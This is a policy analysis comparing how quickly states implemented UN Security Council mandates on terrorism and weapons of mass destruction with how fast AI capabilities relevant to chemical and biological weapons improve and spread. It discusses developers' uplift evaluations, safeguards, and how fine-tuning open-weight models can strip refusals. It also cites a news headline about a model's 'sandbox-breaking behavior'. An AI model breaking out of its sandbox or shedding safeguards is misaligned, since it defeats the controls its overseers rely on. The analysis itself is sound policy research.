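The Council also improved the prospects of the Terrorist Financing Convention, whose text it had drawn on for Resolution 1373. By 11 September 2001 only four states had joined: Botswana, Britain, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan. In the resolution the Council called on all states to join, and eighteen more had done so by March 2002, enough to bring the treaty into force. Well over a hundred states had joined within about three years, and almost all have now.

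A government that already has to create the offence gives up little more by ratifying, so the resolution removed much of the reason to wait. The Council imposed the duty first and states joined the treaty afterwards, which reversed the usual order. Some of these states would have joined anyway because of the attacks, and the Task Force was also telling governments to ratify. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention may show what happens without all that pressure. It opened in 2005, again after terrorist attacks had put the subject high on the agenda, and two decades later it has only around 120 parties.

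### Foreign fighters and passenger data

In Resolution 2178 of 24 September 2014, the Council required all states to make it a serious crime to travel abroad for terrorism, or to fund or organise such travel. Thousands of foreigners were then joining Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. The resolution specifies the conduct more exactly than Resolution 1373 does, but it also contains no deadline.

Australia had its law 40 days after the vote, but its government had put the bill before parliament on the day of the vote, so the resolution can't have started the work. Australia also sat on the Council that year and knew the resolution was coming. Germany already punished some preparations for terrorism and added the travel offence in June 2015, nine months after the vote. European states also negotiated a regional treaty on the same offences, which opened for signature in October 2015 and took effect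 in July 2017. There is no good figure for the share of states worldwide with such laws, because the Council's counter-terrorism experts mostly describe whole regions in words such as "most" or "few".

Passenger data mandates take much longer to carry out because they require more than a law. In Resolution 2396 of 21 December 2017, the Council required every state to become able to collect and analyse passenger name records, the booking details that airlines hold, but it set no deadline. A government needs the legal power to demand the data, privacy rules, computers that can receive it from dozens of airlines, and people trained to read it. The international standard for how governments and airlines handle the records began to apply only in February 2021, more than three years after the resolution.

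Even the simpler exchange of passport details spread slowly while it was voluntary. UN officials counted 51 states using it in 2015, about a quarter of the membership. The Council made it compulsory in the same 2017 resolution.

The best figures on passenger records come from the European Union, which had adopted its own directive in April 2016 and given member states until 25 May 2018 to pass their laws. Two months after that date, the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 of the 27 states that the directive covered, because they had missed the deadline. By the Commission's review in 2020, about four years after the directive was adopted, 24 of the 26 states still covered had reported complete laws. The Commission can take a late government to court and ask for fines, which neither the OPCW nor the 1540 Committee can do.

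| Duty | Adopted | Deadline for states | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze Taliban funds (1267) | October 1999 | 14 November 1999 | 83 of 191 had reported on sanctions by autumn 2003 |
| Freeze terrorists' funds (1373) | September 2001 | "Without delay" | Canada 4 days, Britain 12 days |
| Outlaw terrorist financing (1373) | September 2001 | None for laws | Almost all jurisdictions by 2015 |
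| Outlaw travel for terrorism (2178) | September 2014 | None | Australia 40 days, Germany 9 months |
| Passenger name records (2396) | December 2017 | None | In the EU, 24 of 26 states had laws by 2020, under an earlier directive |

### What the faster cases have in common

The clearest pattern is that governments act quickly when they can comply without a new law, for example by naming a National Authority, issuing a freezing order or relying on a statute that already refers to the treaty's list. An enabling statute makes some harder duties easy to carry out, but it can't supply inspectors or computers, and British judges have shown that it may not be enough where basic rights are at stake.

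Precision helps mainly when a government also has the power to implement a mandate by order. A list of names, for example, is easy to apply this way. The foreign fighter offences were precise too, but Germany still needed nine months to legislate. The Novichok entries were also very precise, yet more than half of the treaty's members have not confirmed that they control the chemicals listed.

I put less weight on deadlines than their supporters do. The chemical weapons plan missed its deadline by a wide margin, and about half of the EU's members missed theirs. In both cases more laws followed soon afterwards, so a deadline may still speed up the work. The EU eventually did far better than the chemical weapons plan, but it also had a court to enforce the deadline and richer members.

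Outside assessment has a stronger record, at least in getting countries to pass laws. Terrorist financing is the only subject here on which nearly every country has made the main offence a crime, and the only one on which assessors publish ratings that banks act on. The OPCW counts its members' laws but doesn't rate the members, and a third of them still fall short of the minimum. However, the attacks of September 2001 also pushed countries to pass laws on terrorist financing, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed.

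We have fewer than ten mandates to compare, and several of these features often occur together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The countries with the best-documented dates are mostly rich, and several had helped write the rule. Comparisons within a single mandate are more reliable because more is held constant. One compares Canada's regulation with its statute, and the other compares countries that copied the chemical list with those that referred to it. In both, the time taken depended largely on powers and wording that a legislature had settled before the new duty arose.

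## What does binding force achieve before national laws exist?

In most countries, years passed between the vote on Resolution 1540 and the national laws it requires. Supporters of early adoption can argue that its binding force was useful in the meantime. The resolution immediately barred governments from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and no state could opt out. Officials who wanted a law could tell their ministers that the country was already obliged to pass one. Donors and neighbouring countries had a reason to offer help or apply pressure. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the resolution's obligations also prevailed over those in any conflicting treaty.

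The legal reasoning behind these claims is mostly sound, but there is little evidence of practical effects except on officials and donors. Even that evidence comes largely from people who worked on the resolution. A duty owed by the state does not let anyone prosecute a smuggler, refuse an export licence or inspect a laboratory.

### What changed on the day of the vote

The ban on state support took effect on 28 April 2004, but much of it was not new. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear-armed parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already promised not to transfer such weapons to anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. The clauses on assistance in the first two treaties mention help to states and, for biological weapons, international organisations, but not private groups. Resolution 1540 banned help to those groups and also bound governments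 outside the treaties. Syria, for example, had a chemical arsenal but did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013.

There is no well-known case of Resolution 1540 leading a government to stop helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government giving such help would hide it, and one that stopped would be unlikely to say so. The claim that the resolution has this effect therefore rests on legal reasoning and on governments' own assurances to the 1540 Committee.

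The claim that no state can stay outside the resolution is better supported. By 2012 almost every state had voted for it in the Council or endorsed it in another international organisation, according to Cupitt's article for the Arms Control Association. In March 2026 the British diplomat MacNaughtan still called it the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. But Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected it to remove safe havens only "if effective". Malaysia, for example, had no comprehensive export control law in force until 2011.

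In 1992 the International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya's claimed rights under an aviation treaty because, under Article 103, a Council decision on the Lockerbie bombing appeared to prevail over them. Article 103 matters much less for Resolution 1540, because the resolution leaves the three main weapons treaties untouched. A conflict could still arise with a trade or transit agreement if a country stopped a suspicious cargo that it had promised to let through, but world trade rules already contain an exception for duties under the Charter. Article 103 settles only which international duty comes first, so a customs officer would still need a power under national law to open the container.

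### An argument for officials and donors

Officials have clearly used the resolution to justify laws. In *Updates on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Control* (2020), Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat was still citing it to exporters ten years after parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act. This citation is weaker evidence that the argument persuaded ministers in 2010.

Cupitt writes that preparing a thorough report for the Committee also brought together authorities that in many cases had never worked with one another, and that some governments wrote the task into officials' job descriptions. Two officials told Arms Control Today much the same about drawing up national plans. Cupitt was one of the Committee's experts, one of the officials worked for the American government, and the other was associated with the Committee, so all three had reason to see value in the process. Still, the effect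 is plausible, and a government can get it without passing a law.

In 2011 the G8 leaders made help with Resolution 1540 one of four priorities for the future of the Global Partnership, according to 1540 Compass, a journal about the resolution. The G8 countries had started the programme in 2002, and much of its early work was in the former Soviet Union. The Stimson Center's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Part II* used the Caribbean as an example to argue for assistance that would also address terrorism and illicit trafficking. A region with few weapons-related industries might not otherwise have interested donors who cared about nuclear and chemical weapons.

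Cupitt is more cautious about cooperation between governments. He found considerable evidence that the resolution changed what international organisations did, and 27 of them met in Vienna in December 2010 to coordinate their work on it. But he thought it unclear whether the resolution had led states to cooperate more outside those organisations. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst noted that the Committee's only way to put pressure on an uncooperative state was to report it to the Council, which might at least draw public attention.

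### What only a national law can do

In the 1980s a Dutch trader supplied chemicals that Saddam Hussein's government turned into weapons and used against Iraqi Kurds. Bauer (2013), in *WMD-related dual-use trade control offences in the European Union*, explains that the exports from the Netherlands broke no trade law at the time, and that no law controlled arranging sales between other countries. Dutch prosecutors eventually won a conviction under a law on wartime crimes, but only because the chemicals had by then been used to kill people, whereas an export offence would have let them act when the first shipment left.

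The same problem can arise when laboratory suppliers sell dangerous organisms. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. American law punished making a biological weapon, but possessing the bacteria was not in itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order. An international duty to secure dangerous materials would not have given an inspector the right to enter Harris's home or a register to check him against. After the case, Congress required laboratories to register before they could receive such organisms.

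Licensing also depends on what national rules cover. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry responded to allegations that traders in Singapore had sent AI chips to Malaysia under false declarations. It said the chips were not on Malaysia's control list and that there had been no breach of the Strategic Trade Act (The Star, *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case*, 2025). Exporters needed a permit only after the ministry used the Act's catch-all clause on 14 July (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, 2025). Malaysia's duties under the resolution had not changed between March and July, though it is doubtful whether they cover such chips at all.

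### The weakest-link argument

In a piece published by APLN, Asada argues that sensitive items can easily spread from or through states that do not control them. On this view, it is worth binding even small and remote states, because a trafficker may need only one country without controls.

One of Bauer's cases shows how a trader can route goods through one country after another. In 2006 a British businessman was waiting for official advice about exporting gyrocompasses, which can be used in missiles as well as civilian navigation. He sent several to a company in Malta, a shipment that needed no licence because both countries were in the EU, and the company declared them for export to Iran. A Maltese customs officer who had just been trained to recognise such goods became suspicious and inspected them. Malta refused a licence, and the goods went back to Britain. The businessman then shipped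 two of them to Iran through Norway.

However, all three countries had export controls, so the case is also a warning against relying on laws alone. Bauer writes that people assume traffickers look for weak states, but that this is difficult to prove. Traffickers also use countries with the best ports, airports and export agencies. The Khan network needed factories and trusted contacts, so a country with neither would have been of little use to it, however weak its laws.

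One weak state matters most when a trafficker can buy everything there and ship it directly to the buyer, because nothing then stops the shipment. It matters less when the shipment must also pass through countries with controls. Suppose a shipment has to pass through three countries, each with an independent 30% chance of stopping it. It gets through about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If one country drops its controls, the figure rises to 49%, so the other two still stop about half the shipments.

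A state without weapons-related industry or transit trade may matter little, but its shipping registry can also matter. Liberia and Panama run two of the world's largest registries, and the United States signed agreements with both so that it could board suspect ships flying their flags. The official associated with the Committee told Arms Control Today that a landlocked country has different priorities. Heupel's *Implementing UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recommended directing more assistance at a wider circle of key risk states, which makes sense if countries differ this much.

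The weakest-link argument is also a problem for defenders of early binding force. If one uncontrolled country is enough for traffickers, they can keep using the slowest country until it has working controls, and binding all the others on the same day gives little protection in the meantime. Early progress in the important states does help if one country is usually not enough, but then it matters less that the Council bound every state.

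### Prosecutions

Convictions under laws that states passed because of Resolution 1540 would be good evidence that the duty eventually reached traffickers, but they are hard to find. The nearest example in Bauer's survey is from Croatia, where a court imposed a two-year prison term and a five-year suspended sentence under an export control act from 2004. The resolution was adopted the same year and may have prompted the act, but Bauer does not say that it did, and Croatia was also preparing to join the EU, which had controlled such exports since 1995.

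Most of her other cases rest on older laws. British prosecutors, for example, used a customs act from 1979. But in 2009 the EU widened its export rules to cover more brokering and transit, in line with Resolution 1540. A conviction under the new brokering or transit rules would be easier to trace to the Council than one for an ordinary illegal export.

Prosecutors depend on national law even when the Council gives much more precise orders. In December 2006 the Council restricted trade with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The EU adopted matching rules in 2007, and in 2010 German prosecutors charged suspects under Germany's own Foreign Trade Act. The German court then had to ask the European Court of Justice what some of the EU's terms meant, including "making available", and the case was still pending in 2013.

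The number of convictions can understate what a law achieves. British authorities stopped a shipment of carbon fibre bound for Iran, but a court acquitted the agent, who had said the fibre was for tennis rackets. Bauer argues that such a case is not necessarily a failure if the aim is to prevent proliferation. A conviction can also achieve little. In 2001 a British company exported aluminium to Pakistan after the government had refused it a licence because of the risk that the metal would go into a weapons programme. The company was fined £1,000, and the middleman who arranged the sale could not be charged because he had not exported anything himself.

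### False assurance

A law that nobody enforces could do harm if other governments rely on it. The 1540 Committee's matrices do not show how well a law works, yet Cupitt reports that experts for other UN committees used them as a baseline for understanding national export and border controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also relied heavily on the matrices for a "report card" before the 2012 nuclear security summit. A supplier that trusted a matrix entry for an unenforced law might check a shipment less carefully than if the entry were blank.

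There is no documented case of a weapon or its ingredients getting through for this reason, so the harm is a plausible risk. The first step toward that harm, laws that exist mainly on paper, is better established, as the many unused laws on terrorist financing suggest. Bauer adds that penalties are hardly effective if people know nobody enforces them.

Reporting can become a burden. CISAC's *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007), a Stanford University study, warned of "reporting fatigue" and said the Committee should ask how vigorously states applied their laws in practice. In a small ministry, the officials who fill in the report may also be the ones who would have to write the licensing rules.

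### Islamic State's chemical attacks

Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria more than ten years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540. A joint panel of the UN and the OPCW found the group responsible for firing sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, at Umm Hawsh, Syria, in September 2016. Two women were exposed, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). In February 2024, an OPCW team found "reasonable grounds" to blame the group for an attack on the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015. Eleven people had symptoms of mustard exposure, according to Rozei's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* (2024). L'Orient Today reports that an attack on Marea eleven days earlier killed at least one infant.

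OPCW experts confirmed that sulfur mustard had been used against Kurdish fighters in Iraq in 2015. A UN team investigating Islamic State's crimes later concluded that the group had made chemical weapons and used them in Iraq, including at Taza Khurmatu in March 2016.

The OPCW team identified four individuals behind the Marea attack but did not name them publicly. The OPCW (2024) explained that the team is not a judicial body and cannot assign criminal responsibility. Assigning it requires a court with jurisdiction and an offence to apply.

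These attacks show that Resolution 1540 did not make chemical weapons unobtainable for armed groups, but they do not show that it failed in general. Islamic State governed the territory where it made and fired the weapons, so Iraqi and Syrian inspectors could not have enforced even a good law there. Better controls in other countries might have made the weapons harder to produce, but finding out would require tracing the group's ingredients and equipment.

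The limited scale of these attacks also does not show that the resolution worked. The group may have lacked skilled chemists, or lost them and their workshops in the war. The deadliest chemical attacks in Syria are even weaker evidence about the resolution's effect, because investigators attributed several of them to the government, and a government's use of its own weapons is a matter for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The joint panel blamed the government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed around 100 people.

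### The counterfactual problem

Nobody can know how many attacks would have happened without Resolution 1540. The Council bound every state on the same day, which left no unbound states for comparison. A treaty that states joined at different times would have allowed at least a rough comparison.

Attacks of this kind are also too rare for a simple before-and-after count to show whether the resolution prevented any. If major attacks by non-state groups occurred independently of each other, once every ten years on average, there would be about a 37% chance of a decade without one even if the resolution had no effect. A count would probably also miss plots abandoned because a supplier refused to sell.

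An effect on national laws is easier to detect, because researchers can look at subjects that the resolution covers and the treaties do not. Examples include the EU's 2009 rules on brokering and transit and the spread of bans on transporting chemical weapons. But this evidence concerns what happened after governments had begun to legislate. To measure the duty's effect before then, researchers would need internal government records, such as a cabinet paper that cites the resolution as the reason to refuse a sale.

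## How fast do weapons-relevant AI capabilities improve and spread?

In mid-2025 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began treating some of their models as possibly able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, although neither had proof that they could. Anthropic has since made the same judgment about most of its major models. It has also concluded each time, most recently in November 2026, that its models cannot yet replace the rare experts who could develop a new kind of weapon.

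Controlled experiments are more reassuring but older. In the largest one, novices with AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a demanding set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of that size with models from 2026. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trail the best closed models by roughly four to eight months.

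### The developers' own thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The developer chooses the level and decides whether a model has reached it, sometimes after outside groups have run their own tests.

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other help, such as the internet. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model's uplift reached the company's threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

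OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent system card* treats the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for products that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this and was acting as a precaution. The safeguards included training the product to refuse suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). In August OpenAI put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same class, with the same caveat.

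These dates show when each company had enough doubt to act. A model may have gained the ability earlier, or may still lack it.

| Release | Model | Developer's decision | Developer's caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards | Could not rule out the uplift |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" | No definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Treated as "High" | No definitive evidence |
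| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Known weapons yes, novel weapons no | "Much less clear" than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Known weapons yes, novel weapons no | |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Known weapons yes, novel weapons no | "Some uncertainty" |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Known weapons yes, novel weapons no | Classed by comparison with earlier models |
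| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Novel weapons no | Weak judgment about what is new or important |

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes the higher one, CB-2, as the ability to replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

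On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had cautiously put in that class. In its summary for Fable 5.1, the company acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. It is more confident in its judgment about CB-2. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice.

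A model marked "no" for novel weapons in the table could still help groups other than beginners. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could still significantly help well-resourced groups.

Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5, the small, fast, cheap model it released in October 2026, as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold. It based that decision on automated tests alone because Haiku is well behind its best models. About seventeen months earlier, the same concern had first led Anthropic to restrict its largest model.

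### Outside views of the latest decision

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes an exercise in which experts used the model on two research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

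Graders estimated the time savings, and participants judged for themselves what they could have done alone. A control group working on the same problems without the model would have been a better test. The model may still save experts more time than its predecessor did, since the estimated saving rose from 8.4 to 15 days, but it has not made their plans workable.

The same blogger agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but objects that the company has not said which result would have led to the opposite decision. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026. It also criticised the evaluation for relying on exercises with human experts, which are hard to repeat for every release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated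 definition of the threshold for novel weapons, so decisions before and after the change may refer to different levels of ability.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked people from misusing its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The company's own account doesn't show whether those people could have succeeded with the model's help.

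### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only.

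From late June to late August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trained in safety and in using AI, but not in biology. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the results reflect what the models could do rather than what the companies allowed.

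Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

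Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

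The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect, although a very large effect on a typical task looks unlikely.

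The participants' behaviour suggests why the models helped so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task, and novices were unlikely to notice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

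### What the trial can say about newer models

The trial gives a baseline for novices using mid-2025 models. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because later models, more practised users and tools that automate laboratory work could all increase the benefit.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the five tasks into one project. A better model might not help much with those obstacles, so the next trial would not necessarily find a large effect.

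Tests on a computer give very different results from laboratory tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory participants could also use, so newer models can't explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from the tasks, although accuracy on a computer and success at a laboratory bench are different measures.

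OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. Yet novices who could ask o3 for help in the laboratory showed little detectable benefit in the trial. High scores on written tests are therefore poor evidence of what a beginner can do with the same model.

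*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the main human-participant studies, most of which were small.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team study, 2024 | 15 teams | AI and internet against internet only | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial | No significant uplift |
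| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models, 2025 | Not given | Controlled trial and expert testing | 2.53 times for Opus 4, 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | About 1.4 times per task, interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The positive results are more recent, which fits the view that models have become more useful. But the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and measures, so the table does not give a rate of improvement. Neither of the two laboratory studies found a significant benefit on its main measure.

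Even a reliable measure of uplift would not directly measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They had very little history to go on, but it is reasonable to expect risk to rise less than skill, since most people who could learn these techniques do not want to cause an outbreak.

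### The length of tasks that models can complete

Because there are so few trials, people often use general progress in AI to estimate how fast the danger is growing. One common measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time.

This length doubles about every four months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The institute's figure is for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in a year, and it would have grown sixteenfold between July 2025, when the laboratory trial was under way, and November 2026.

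That factor is not a reliable guide to weapons work, because the tasks behind the measure are mostly software tasks, which a model can do alone on a computer and a program can often check. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill, and the person making it may not notice the model's mistakes. The trial and the computer-based study show how much the benefit from models of the same generation can differ between the two settings. A model that can work alone for twice as long could help a great deal with planning but hardly at all with keeping cells alive.

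The trend is more relevant to work done on a computer than to manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, have outperformed the median expert on some biological design tasks and on laboratory automation. If automated laboratories take over more of the manual work, the time horizon could become a better guide. For now, it is mainly evidence that a trial from mid-2025 is badly out of date.

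METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. To estimate this length, researchers need enough tasks that the model fails. The best models now complete most of the tasks in the set, and few of the tasks are long, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. That makes it hard to tell from recent values whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

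### How soon open-weight models follow

A capability becomes much harder to control once it is available in an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

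Four months may be too short an estimate. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier. These comparisons are rough because the scores have margins of error of several points.

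Other measures also suggest a longer delay. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, on cyber tasks only. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber in October. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would become nearly eight. It could exaggerate the gap, because its analysis relies partly on private tests and some researchers run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse.

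None of these estimates covers biology or chemistry. The delay could be longer for weapons than for programming if developers leave dangerous material out of training data, or shorter because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers.

Open-weight models have already passed the first closed models that got extra biological safeguards in general ability. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch's index, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 145.8 two months later, in July 2025. GPT-5 scores 150.0, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after about eight months. The scores' margins of error overlap, and a higher score doesn't prove that a model is equally useful for making a weapon. Still, if the precautions of 2025 were justified, the concern behind them probably also applies to models that anyone can now download.

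Capabilities can also spread without a developer's consent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic complains of illicit distillation, in which others train a model on Claude's answers. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights (its trained parameters) and gain its capabilities with almost no delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better.

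### Why nobody can recall published weights

A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change its safeguards after release. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. It kept the blocks on sensitive work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company could tighten the filters again just as quickly, close a user's account or withdraw the model.

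An open-weight developer gives up these options when it publishes the weights, because every download is a complete copy that works without the developer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists about 501 billion parameters for Beam, an American open-weight model from November 2026. At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting the weights from a website doesn't affect the copies people have already saved or passed on. The developer usually doesn't know who has those copies, and it can't see what users ask the model.

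Safeguards inside the model are also weaker once people have the weights. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures describe the model as released, but someone with a copy can train it further, which can remove the refusals, and can run it without any outside filter. Running a model of this size takes powerful hardware, which not everyone who can store it has, though a determined group could rent it.

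A rule adopted after an open-weight model is released can still forbid further distribution, require hosting companies to check what their customers run, and punish people who misuse the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The most important deadline for these models is therefore the day of publication. That day may come only months after a closed model reaches the same level, whereas many states needed years to pass their laws under Resolution 1540.

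A rule that takes effect after a model is published can still help. Users can improve the model by adding tools or training it on new data, but they usually lack the computing power to make it as capable as the next generation. If the most dangerous capabilities are still to come, the rule could prevent the release of a more dangerous model.

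## Could a Council mandate on AI misuse take effect in time?

Seven months passed between the first proposal for Resolution 1540 and the Council's vote. At the recent pace of AI progress, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would more than triple in that time. Pakistan, the fastest of the countries with well-documented dates, had its law exactly a year after the proposal, and in a year task length would grow eightfold.

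A Council mandate on AI misuse would therefore probably take effect in national law only after several more generations of models. How much this delay matters depends on what the mandate requires. Only a few countries need rules for AI developers, and some legislatures have already passed them. Most countries need controls on dangerous materials and laboratories, but Resolution 1540 already requires those, and they don't have to change with every new model.

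### Months of negotiation and doublings of ability

The length of the tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.4 during a seven-month delay (7/4 = 1.75 doublings, and 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4).

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal to Council vote | 7 | 1.75 | 3.4 times |
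| Council vote to Pakistan's law | 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Council vote to India's law (June 2005) | 13 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Council vote to Malaysia's law | 72 | 18 | More than 250,000 times |

In the last row, a model that starts with one-hour tasks ends with tasks that would take a person more than a century of full-time work. That result is absurd, so this calculation should not be extended over many years.

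Even over the seven months of Council negotiations, growth in AI ability depends heavily on the doubling time. Ability would grow fivefold if it doubled every three months, but only twofold if it doubled every seven.

The comparison does show that a rule tied to particular models, or to a fixed level of ability, could already be out of date when the Council adopts it. Developers' own ratings have changed about as quickly. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, noted that OpenAI's framework of late 2023 rated the risk of its models helping with weapons of mass destruction as low. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI revised its scale in between, so the two ratings are not strictly comparable, but a government that relied on the first would have had to reconsider within two years.

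The measure comes mostly from software tasks, so the comparison does not show that the danger triples in seven months. It also does not show that a slow law is useless, because a licence requirement for a toxic chemical works the same way whichever AI model the buyer has consulted.

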